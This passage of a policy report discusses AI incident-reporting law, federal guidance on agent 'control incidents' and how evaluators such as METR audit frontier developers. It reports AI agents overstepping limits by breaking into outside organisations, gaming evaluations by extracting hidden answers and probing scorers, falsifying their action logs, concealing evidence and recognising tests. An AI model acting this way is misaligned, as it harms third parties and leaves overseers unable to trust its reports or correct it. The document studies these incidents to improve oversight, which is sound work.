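The November meeting also produced a recommendation that regulators be more lenient with companies after cyber incidents for 12 months, possibly longer. Bloomberg got the 12-month figure from an administration official who asked not to be named. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays that report and credits Semafor with earlier details of the meeting. According to the official, agencies' older standards for taking action after a cyber incident may be outdated and may discourage companies from sharing important information.

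News accounts disagree about whom it would protect:

- Bloomberg, as relayed by Shorouk News, describes it as a way to encourage AI companies to report serious security incidents.
- CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes options to help critical infrastructure providers report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences.
- Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed.
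- LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) describes relief for AI companies whose own models carry out attacks.

Geller's version is the most convincing because he quotes the task force directly. The quotation refers to organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which describes victims. His version is also partly compatible with Bloomberg's account, since an AI company can be a victim too. A hospital attacked by an agent would benefit, but the developer that released the agent probably would not.

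The recommendation doesn't change anyone's legal liability by itself. Each agency would have to adopt it, and even then state attorneys general and private victims could still sue.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire in December 2026, provides a related protection. It shields companies that monitor their networks and share information about digital threats, and it limits how regulators can use the threat information that companies give the government. An attack by an escaped agent could produce information that the Act covers, such as the technique the agent used to break in, but a false police tip would not.

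### Penalties and protection

The argument for penalties starts from the developer's incentives. A company that finds an embarrassing incident in its own logs may be the only one that knows about it. Reporting the incident exposes the company to bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit, while it may face no consequences for keeping quiet.

Suppose that reporting would cost a developer $20 million, and that a hidden incident has a 20% chance of coming out. A purely self-interested company would report only if the expected cost of hiding was higher. With a penalty P for concealment on top of the original $20 million, that means:

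0.2 × (20 + P) > 20, so P must be more than $80 million.

If legal protection cut the cost of reporting to $5 million, the penalty needed to encourage reporting would depend on whether a company that hid an incident and got caught kept that protection. If it lost the protection, reporting would be cheaper than hiding when 0.2 × (20 + P) > 5, so a penalty (P) above $5 million would be enough. If it kept the protection, the penalty would have to be more than $20 million. The figures are invented, but they show why a rule that protects only companies that report needs much smaller penalties.

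The argument for protecting incident reports is that companies would report more candidly as well as more often. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that a useful report may describe exactly what failed and what engineers knew at the time. A plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same details, so a company's lawyers have good reason to remove them. A large penalty for failing to report could then produce many prompt reports that reveal very little.

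ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a broader trade, in which developers of AI agents would get immunity from liability in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warns in a commentary that such safe harbours are risky because nobody knows how large the dangers are or how well the proposed precautions work. It thinks the case for liability is especially strong when a product harms outsiders, who could not negotiate terms with the company.

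That is a persuasive reason to keep a developer's incident report out of court without shielding the developer from liability for the incident. If an AI agent breaks into a clinic's computers, the clinic should still be able to sue the developer and prove the break-in from server logs, while the developer's confidential account of what went wrong could stay out of court. The developer would lose little by being candid with the government, and the clinic would keep any evidence it could have obtained without the report.

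### The guidance of 16 October

The day after the SIF's first meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. They define a "control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator set to define the task or to keep humans in charge. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

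An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. National Law Review explains that a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, whereas a control incident originates from the AI system. A single event can be both kinds of incident.

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its test environment and steals passwords from another company | Yes | Yes, at the other company |
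| An attacker hides instructions on a web page, and an agent follows them and leaks files | No, because an attacker directed it | Yes |
| An agent makes a large payment that nobody authorised, from an account it may use | Yes | Probably not |
| A thief copies a model's weights | No | Yes |
| A firewall stops an agent that is trying to reach the internet | Probably a near-miss | Probably not |

Excluding attackers makes analysis easier but could delay reports in an emergency. In the first hours, a developer may not know whether an agent acted on its own or followed an attacker's hidden instruction. If the developer waits to find out before reporting, the warning may come too late. A first report should cover both possibilities and leave the classification for later.

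The ten practices run from preparation to public disclosure:

1. Give agents only the access they need, restrict their network connections to an approved list, and build ways to stop them quickly.
2. Prepare staff with drills, bring in outside auditors, and start a run only if senior leaders accept the risk.
3. Monitor the model, the software around it, the computers it runs on and the network. Plant "canaries", which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone out of bounds.
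4. Test the monitors by attacking them, and stop agents from interfering with them or their logs.
5. Preserve evidence, including model weights, logs and the actions that the controls rejected.
6. Shut down the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones, and cancel any credentials they accessed.
7. Before restarting, rebuild from verified copies and check that the new controls would have caught the incident.
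8. Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, and share timelines and transcripts with their response teams.
9. Meet any legal duty to report, then voluntarily tell CAISI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center about control incidents and near-misses.
10. Share details with the public where appropriate, as early as feasible.

The seventh practice includes "training-safe recovery", an idea specific to AI. If an incident happens during training, the repair should not reinforce the bad behaviour or make it harder to detect. For example, a developer that penalised a model only when a monitor detected the behaviour might teach the model to avoid detection.

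The agencies are asking for a lot of evidence. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile their rules on deleting data with the guidance before an incident happens. It also notes that the guidance does not address legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. A company that volunteers a frank report therefore gets no new protection. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, so the guidance may be quoted in a lawsuit against a company that ignores it.

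The TechRadar article criticises the agencies for writing for developers and evaluators when most of the affected organisations were neither. The criticism is fair with regard to preparation, since the guidance does not explain how a hospital can recognise a stray agent in its logs. But under the eighth practice, operators should warn an affected hospital and help it investigate, which is more than any federal law required of them.

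MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a possible two-part update to NIST's main guide on incident response. One part would cover cyber incidents involving AI systems, and the other would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

### The cyber reporting laws

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is the broadest federal reporting law, but companies do not yet have to comply. CISA proposed the rule implementing it in April 2024, missed its latest target of September 2026, and sent the final version to the Office of Management and Budget on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The rule is likely to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

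The proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, including energy, finance, healthcare and information technology. An organisation would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

Under CIRCIA, regulators generally may not base enforcement on information they obtained only through a report, and courts may not admit the report as evidence. If an organisation fails to report, CISA can ask it for information and then issue a subpoena. CISA can share what it obtains by subpoena with prosecutors and regulators, so an organisation that doesn't report can lose these protections.

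CIRCIA's weakness for AI incidents is that it puts the duty to report on the organisation that experiences the incident. If it had been in force in July, Hugging Face might have had to report the attack on its platform. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, would not have had to report it unless the agents had also seriously compromised OpenAI's own systems. Many victims also don't know that an AI agent was responsible, and only the developer can tell them.

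Securities law has a similar gap. A listed company must disclose a material cybersecurity incident to the SEC within four business days of deciding that it is material. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* recommends that companies plan for this duty alongside CIRCIA. The SEC's definition covers unauthorised events that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. If an AI agent at Google broke into a hospital's network, the harm to the hospital would not count under this rule. Google might still have to report the event if the agent had first defeated security controls on Google's own network and the event mattered to investors. The disclosure would also be public, so the company would probably leave out technical details that other defenders need.

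### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, solved a comparable problem in 2021 without a new statute or a full rulemaking. It already had the power to require manufacturers to keep records and file reports so that it could look for safety defects. It used that power to issue a standing order to 108 companies that made or operated automated vehicles or cars with advanced driver assistance.

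A company must report certain crashes if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This window stops companies from leaving out crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver at the last moment. The order originally gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes, but since June 2025 they have had five. A company that fails to report can face penalties of about $28,000 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

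In the first ten months or so, companies reported 130 crashes involving automated driving systems and 392 involving driver assistance. Teslas accounted for 273 of the 392. This does not show that Teslas were more dangerous, because many Teslas sent crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers often depended on customer complaints. NHTSA also did not collect the distance each fleet had driven, so nobody could calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

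Even so, the order exposed Cruise's omission of an important fact. In October 2023 one of the company's driverless taxis in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and later agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report.

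The closest equivalent for AI is probably section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows the agency to order "annual or special" reports. The FTC could order each frontier developer to report, within five days of discovery, any incident in which an AI agent reached an outside system without authorisation. An order to fewer than ten companies might not need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, though the FTC would have to deal with the presumption that a request to a whole industry involves ten or more. NHTSA's order went to far more companies and needed approval.

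The FTC would have a weaker legal basis than NHTSA for requiring these reports. Congress gave NHTSA its reporting power specifically for vehicle safety, and a developer could argue that a stream of five-day reports goes beyond the "special" reports section 6(b) describes. The penalty for failing to file is also less than $1,000 a day, which is negligible for a frontier developer, so a court order to comply would matter more.

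### NASA's aviation reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a programme to collect reports of near-misses. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports as a neutral party. NASA understands aviation but cannot punish pilots. The FAA pays for most of the system.

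A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a report. Analysts read it and may call the sender for more details. They then remove names and other identifying facts, return the part of the form that identifies the sender, and add the rest to a public database. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA sends an alert to the FAA or others who can fix it.

The FAA will not fine the sender or suspend their licence for a violation if it was inadvertent, the sender reported it within 10 days, and the FAA has not found another violation by them in the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and the FAA may still record that a violation took place.

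NASA has received more than two million reports, which is strong evidence that people will report mistakes to a body they trust. However, the reports cannot be used to estimate how common each mistake is, because some people report far more readily than others.

Reports would be harder to anonymize in frontier AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots can make the same error at the same airport, but a description of an agent and its test environment might immediately reveal which of six companies was involved. The system might therefore work better for individual engineers' near-misses, with the technical details combined across several companies before publication.

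Developers would also have to trust the agency that receives their reports. CAISI, like NASA, has expertise and cannot punish anyone. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which suspended two of Anthropic's models after learning of a jailbreak. The NSA, the other recipient in the October guidance, helps decide which models the government treats as covered frontier models. Before sending a frank report, a developer would want a written promise that neither agency would pass it to officials who impose export controls. The promise would need an exception for immediate danger, just as NASA does not protect reports of crimes.

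### The Medicare portal and the visa applications

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance payments. OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach 84 days later, in September, according to TechRadar.

In Anthropic's case, a test model submitted 20 US visa applications through a public State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. The department did not process them because they were incomplete, and it said its systems had not been compromised. In its public report, Anthropic described a model that could not load a practice copy of a government form, found the real website and submitted the form there. The report does not name the agency, but Hoefer identifies it as the State Department.

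| Federal channel | Medicare portal | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | Not in force, and written for victims | Not in force, and exempts federal agencies that report under their own law |
| SEC disclosure | OpenAI was not a listed company | Anthropic was not a listed company |
| Defence contract clause | No known effect on defence data | No known effect on defence data |
| GSA's AI clause | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |
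| Federal agencies' duty to report to CISA | No US agency's system was involved | Probably did not apply, because the department found no compromise |
| SIF's demand of 9 October | Came after OpenAI had told Australia | Came a day after Anthropic had told the department |
| Guidance of 16 October | Would recommend telling Services Australia, CAISI and the NSA | Would recommend telling the State Department, CAISI and the NSA |

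On these facts, federal law did not require either developer to tell anyone by any date. State law would not have required it either. California's reporting duty for frontier developers, in force since January 2026, mainly covers catastrophic harm, loss of control that injures or kills someone, and models that deceive their developer in dangerous ways.

Australian law also puts much of the duty on the victim. Under its data breach scheme, an organisation that holds personal information must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if serious harm is likely. Services Australia could not assess a breach it did not know about. A duty on the developer would have helped more, provided it covered foreign victims. The European Union's AI Act comes closer, since it makes developers of the most powerful models report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates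 AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to that office, although it is debatable whether the breach met the Act's definition of a serious incident.

The visa case would probably count as a control incident, because the model left the practice task and sent false information to a real agency. The main doubt is whether incomplete forms that nobody processed are "significant". If they are not, the case was at least a near-miss, because complete forms could have put invented people into a national security screening system.

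Anthropic discovered the applications in late September, informed the State Department on 8 October and contacted the SIF the next day. The State Department therefore heard about them at least 38 days after the last August application and at least 130 days after the one in May. Most of that delay came before Anthropic discovered the applications. It had begun reviewing its records in July, starting with cybersecurity tests, and only later searched for less serious cases in tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access.

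Requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the State Department's warning forward by at least five days, but Anthropic would not have found the applications any sooner. An alert whenever a test model submitted a form to a government website could have revealed the first application in May, before the model sent the other 19.

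## What independent evaluators examine and the access they need

An independent evaluator can check a developer's account of an incident such as the visa applications, but only as far as the developer gives it access to models, records and staff. Much of the public evidence on how such checks work comes from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and assesses the risks of developing them.

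### Four kinds of work

Some evaluators measure what a model can do. In 2025, for example, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes. The true task length could have been anywhere from 75 minutes to almost six hours.

Some evaluators test safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or software that watches AI agents for bad behaviour. Good safeguards can make a capable model fairly safe, and even a weaker model can be risky without them, so an evaluator that measures only capabilities can't judge how dangerous a product is. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher working inside Anthropic needed only modest effort to get past the software that monitors the company's AI agents, although current models would find this very hard.

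Evaluators also audit developers' claims. For example, Anthropic has set a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up the company's own research, and said in August 2026 that its models had not reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

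An investigation starts from an incident and tries to establish what happened and why. In the main example, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part.

### What each level of access permits

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help a criminal break into a hospital's network. The strength of the evaluator's conclusion depends on what the developer provides.

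An evaluator with access only to the public interface sends requests as any customer would. If the model produces a working attack, the evaluator has shown that customers can get one. If the model refuses, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a safeguard stopped it, and a cleverer request might still succeed.

Testing a version without safeguards removes much of this doubt. Giving both versions the same tasks also shows how much the safeguards block. A failure is still weak evidence that the model lacks the skill. The evaluator may have set the model up badly, or the model may have done worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging.

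A model's written reasoning can help explain a failure. Many models write out their working before they answer, and developers usually show customers only a summary. The full text, known as the chain of thought, can reveal that a model gave up, cheated or suspected it was being tested. The text can explain a failure only if it reflects how the model actually reaches its answer. METR found that the most advanced models did rely on written reasoning for hard tasks, but its evidence included developers' own statements that they had not trained the reasoning to look legible.

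An evaluator with access to the model's weights can study its internal workings and train it further, which may bring out abilities that ordinary tests missed. To learn whether the developer follows its own rules when it decides to release a model, the evaluator also needs documents and interviews with staff. For example, a safety policy may require a senior manager to approve each release, but an evaluator can only find out whether this happens from the decision records and the people involved.

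Two METR reviews of the same Anthropic report show how much documents and interviews add. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether Anthropic's argument was coherent but could not independently check its facts. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that, for the section on automated research, METR had 11 weeks with internal test scores, data on training and interviews with the people who build the models. This access let METR question Anthropic's conclusion as well as its reasoning.

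Deeper access makes theft and leaks more likely. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working at the developer's offices or on computers the developer has secured. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend such arrangements, but they also want to stop the developer from watching the tests, since it could train later models to pass them. These aims conflict when the developer owns the building and the computers. One possible answer is a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that hides the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer. Anthropic and UK AISI have helped test this, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

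### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can give. Higher levels require more time and access, and rely less on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can establish | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off; reasoning records; a small amount of internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that take special skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
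| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of training logs; safety documents, incident records and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; whether the company followed its policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs; false statements that matter | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
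| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate audit teams; checks on the computing hardware; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 with some investment. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were unsure about both.

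An auditor working at AAL-1 or AAL-2, the levels recommended now, could catch a company's careless mistakes but would probably miss deliberate deception. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, it gathers its own evidence, such as by repeating some of the company's tests, but still assumes the company is not actively deceiving it. That much trust is reasonable for a first audit of a company that wants to be audited, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty and a questionable one for a law that gave companies a strong reason to cheat.

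The proposal roughly estimates that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the top two levels. Some contributors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for this work. Even if the estimates are several times too low, the largest developers could easily afford the audits, but access and qualified people are scarcer than money.

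All four levels are meant to lead towards a judgement about the whole company. An auditor who examines only the best-known product can assess that product correctly and still miss the main danger, a mistake Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". The danger might come from an internal model with fewer restrictions or a server where a thief could copy the weights.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an early attempt at a broader assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with information on how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made this deployment robust against a serious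 effort to shut it down. These conclusions depended on how the companies monitored their own agents, so an evaluator that had tested only public products could not have reached them.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

Even with good access, an evaluator may have to make choices that determine the result, as METR did when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. It then estimated the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need, so a ten-hour horizon does not mean the model can run for ten hours, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

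The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out how METR would test its work. METR (2026) detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

How an evaluator counts cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if cheating counts as success. If the evaluator discards the five cheating attempts, the rate is 60%, or three out of five. Tasks of this length are therefore longer than the model's time horizon under the first rule and shorter than it under the other two.

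METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures, as METR normally does, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding them gave 71 hours but left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The confidence interval for that estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

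METR's usual rule makes sense as a measure of useful ability, because a customer has no use for a program that only appears to work. But the rule can understate danger, because finding a hidden weakness in a test takes skill that an attacker would value. A model may also cheat on a task that it could have solved honestly. Discarding attempts that involve cheating avoids guessing what the model would otherwise have done, but it also removes much of the evidence about hard tasks.

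METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. That conclusion is plausible, but it depended on METR's judgement, other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An agency that put a time horizon into a rule or contract would need to specify how to count cheating, or a developer could choose the figure that suited it.

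### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but many found a way to communicate through an internal software system. Some then broke into Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the exercises.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood investigated. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, cooperation between agents, and whether the design of the exercises had contributed. They expected to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, which gave them six days in total.

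For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a shared message board, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions with their full reasoning. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, mainly to analyse the data.

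The evaluators could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it, and they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had been given exercises that were impossible to complete as intended, and had started looking for ways to cheat. The agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal the answers. In particular, they were looking for a way past a check for cheating that, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on.

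Some agents also learned to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained such changes, though all the changes the investigators found were small and obvious tests. Redwood's summary of the work, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had evaluated in June. An audit of OpenAI's public products could therefore have missed the model that did most of the damage, as the warning about portfolio blindness suggests. In its June evaluation, METR had also found OpenAI's "extensive monitoring of internal deployments" reassuring. METR published that evaluation on 26 June, the same day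 that one of OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the system that other agents later used as a message board.

To check whether OpenAI had given them complete data, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the records of the agents that had written them. From this they estimated that their records covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. This makes the account of what the agents did fairly reliable, except for the activity missing from the records.

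Other gaps were harder to close. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. It also covered only 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and kept breaking into its own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour.

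METR had earlier proposed that an investigation look for the cause in training and check whether the developer's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. By that standard, the investigation explained well what the agents did but left open how to stop them from doing it again. Federal air crash investigators, by contrast, have a legal right to evidence and don't need the airline's agreement on which questions to ask.

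The investigators also had far more material than three people could read, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. These AI assistants made mistakes that people did not notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One failed to make clear that an agent's action at Hugging Face had been malicious and deceptive. METR found no specific case of the assistants lying, but could not rule out that they had misled it.

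### Tests that reached real organisations

The Hugging Face attack began in an exercise with faulty isolation, and other developers have had similar failures. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents took unauthorised actions in training or tests.

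Anthropic reported more cases in October after reviewing its records, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. In one, the company asked Mythos 5 to work out where a photo was taken. The model found access tokens, which work like passwords for software, and used them to send requests directly to the server behind a government map. In another, it got a token from a state agency's website and used it to collect data without paying the usual fee. Neither task was a hacking exercise, so an evaluator who took precautions only during hacking tests would have missed both.

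Outside evaluators can make the same mistakes. During UK AISI's own test, Mythos 5 pressured a real software maintainer to accept malware. Responsibility can also become unclear when several organisations share the work. Developers get some of their hacking tests from specialist security firms such as Irregular. The firm that designs a test and the developer that runs it may each assume that the other has blocked internet access. If several developers use the same test, one wrong setting could expose all of them.

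An evaluator that runs capable agents needs much the same protections as a developer, including those in the October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA. It also has to protect its accounts, because someone who stole its login could use a version of the model without safeguards. A small non-profit may be an easier target than the developer that trained the model.

After its review, Anthropic stopped using some public evaluations. It moved others to offline copies or rebuilt them so that agents would not reach live websites, and it restricted its models' web browsing tools. These changes are sensible, but they make the tests less like real use. An agent that books travel or researches a company has to deal with real websites, and a model may also find an artificial copy easier to recognise as a test.

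### Models that recognise tests

A model that behaves well only when it detects a test can pass every evaluation and still be dangerous. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason at length about its test environment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which METR reviewed, lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

This makes good results harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had caught and reported the behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, its developer might have fixed the problem, or the model might have learned to hide it. METR noted that OpenAI had already reported a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

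METR considers it impossible to settle this with an ordinary pre-release test. An evaluator would need deep access to the developer's systems to see how the model behaves in everyday work and how training has changed it. Evaluators can also make their tests more realistic or study the model's internal workings for signs that it recognises when it is being tested. But nobody can yet guarantee that a model will behave the same way outside the test.

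### Short visits and few people

The Hugging Face investigation gives unusually direct evidence of how a short visit limits what evaluators can learn. During the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They got most of the other records on the third visit, after pointing out that their data was incomplete. METR says both return visits substantially deepened its understanding and led to major revisions. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public would have received a much less reliable report.

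Time is also short before a release, and an evaluator may have to spend part of it looking for cheating by hand.

Few organisations have the people to do this work. METR provided an example of each of the four kinds of work described above, and the investigation of one of the most serious AI incidents so far depended on three researchers. METR's president, Chris Painter, also testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

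METR has been hiring researchers, engineers and operations staff, but it competes for them with developers that can pay far more. Brundage and colleagues list growing the profession among the most urgent problems and propose an accreditation programme with different grades and specialities. They also suggest that auditors subcontract some of their work, since a single firm is unlikely to have enough experts in cybersecurity, biology, machine learning and corporate governance. Subcontracting would make better use of the existing experts but would not add many new ones.

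### The developer's control over publication

Evaluators usually get confidential access by accepting limits on what they can publish. The terms vary considerably, even among METR's 2026 projects.

| Project and date of publication | What developers provided | What developers could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Their best internal models, full reasoning records and other confidential information | Redact their own confidential information or withdraw silently from the project, but not veto the report |
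| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The final model, a version without the usual guardrails, full reasoning records and answers to a questionnaire | Review and approve the report |
| Hugging Face, August | Agents' messages and records, and conversations with staff | Redact confidential information, apart from the general scope and terms of the work |
| Review on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
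| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November | Internal test scores, data on training and interviews | Redact confidential information, though METR could say that it had done so and whether this affected the findings |

Some of these limits are reasonable, because a report could otherwise give away trade secrets or help attackers. Evaluators report that developers have mostly used their rights with restraint. METR says it did not change its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI's review, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions.

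A right that a developer rarely uses can still influence a report. METR admits that it left some unflattering claims out of the Frontier Risk Report when they were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It did both to stay on good terms with the companies whose cooperation it needs. Because companies could withdraw silently, readers also can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR is at least open about these compromises, and it takes no payment for its risk assessments, although its *Featured Research* page says that developers give it free access to their models.

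METR's November report on Anthropic shows how much redaction can remove. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Rodriguez reports that METR's best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

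That estimate matters because an AI system that speeds up the development of its successor could leave less and less time for safety tests. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers catch up. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Because the evidence is redacted, other experts can't check METR's interpretation. A government agency could do so only if Anthropic agreed to share the evidence or the agency had the power to demand it.

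## How an agency can use outside evaluators

An agency that obtained the evidence Anthropic redacted would still need experts to interpret it. CAISI's budget pays for few such experts, so CAISI would need help from outside evaluators. An agency can hire evaluators, do joint research with them, borrow their staff or accept results from testers it has approved.

### Contracts and research agreements

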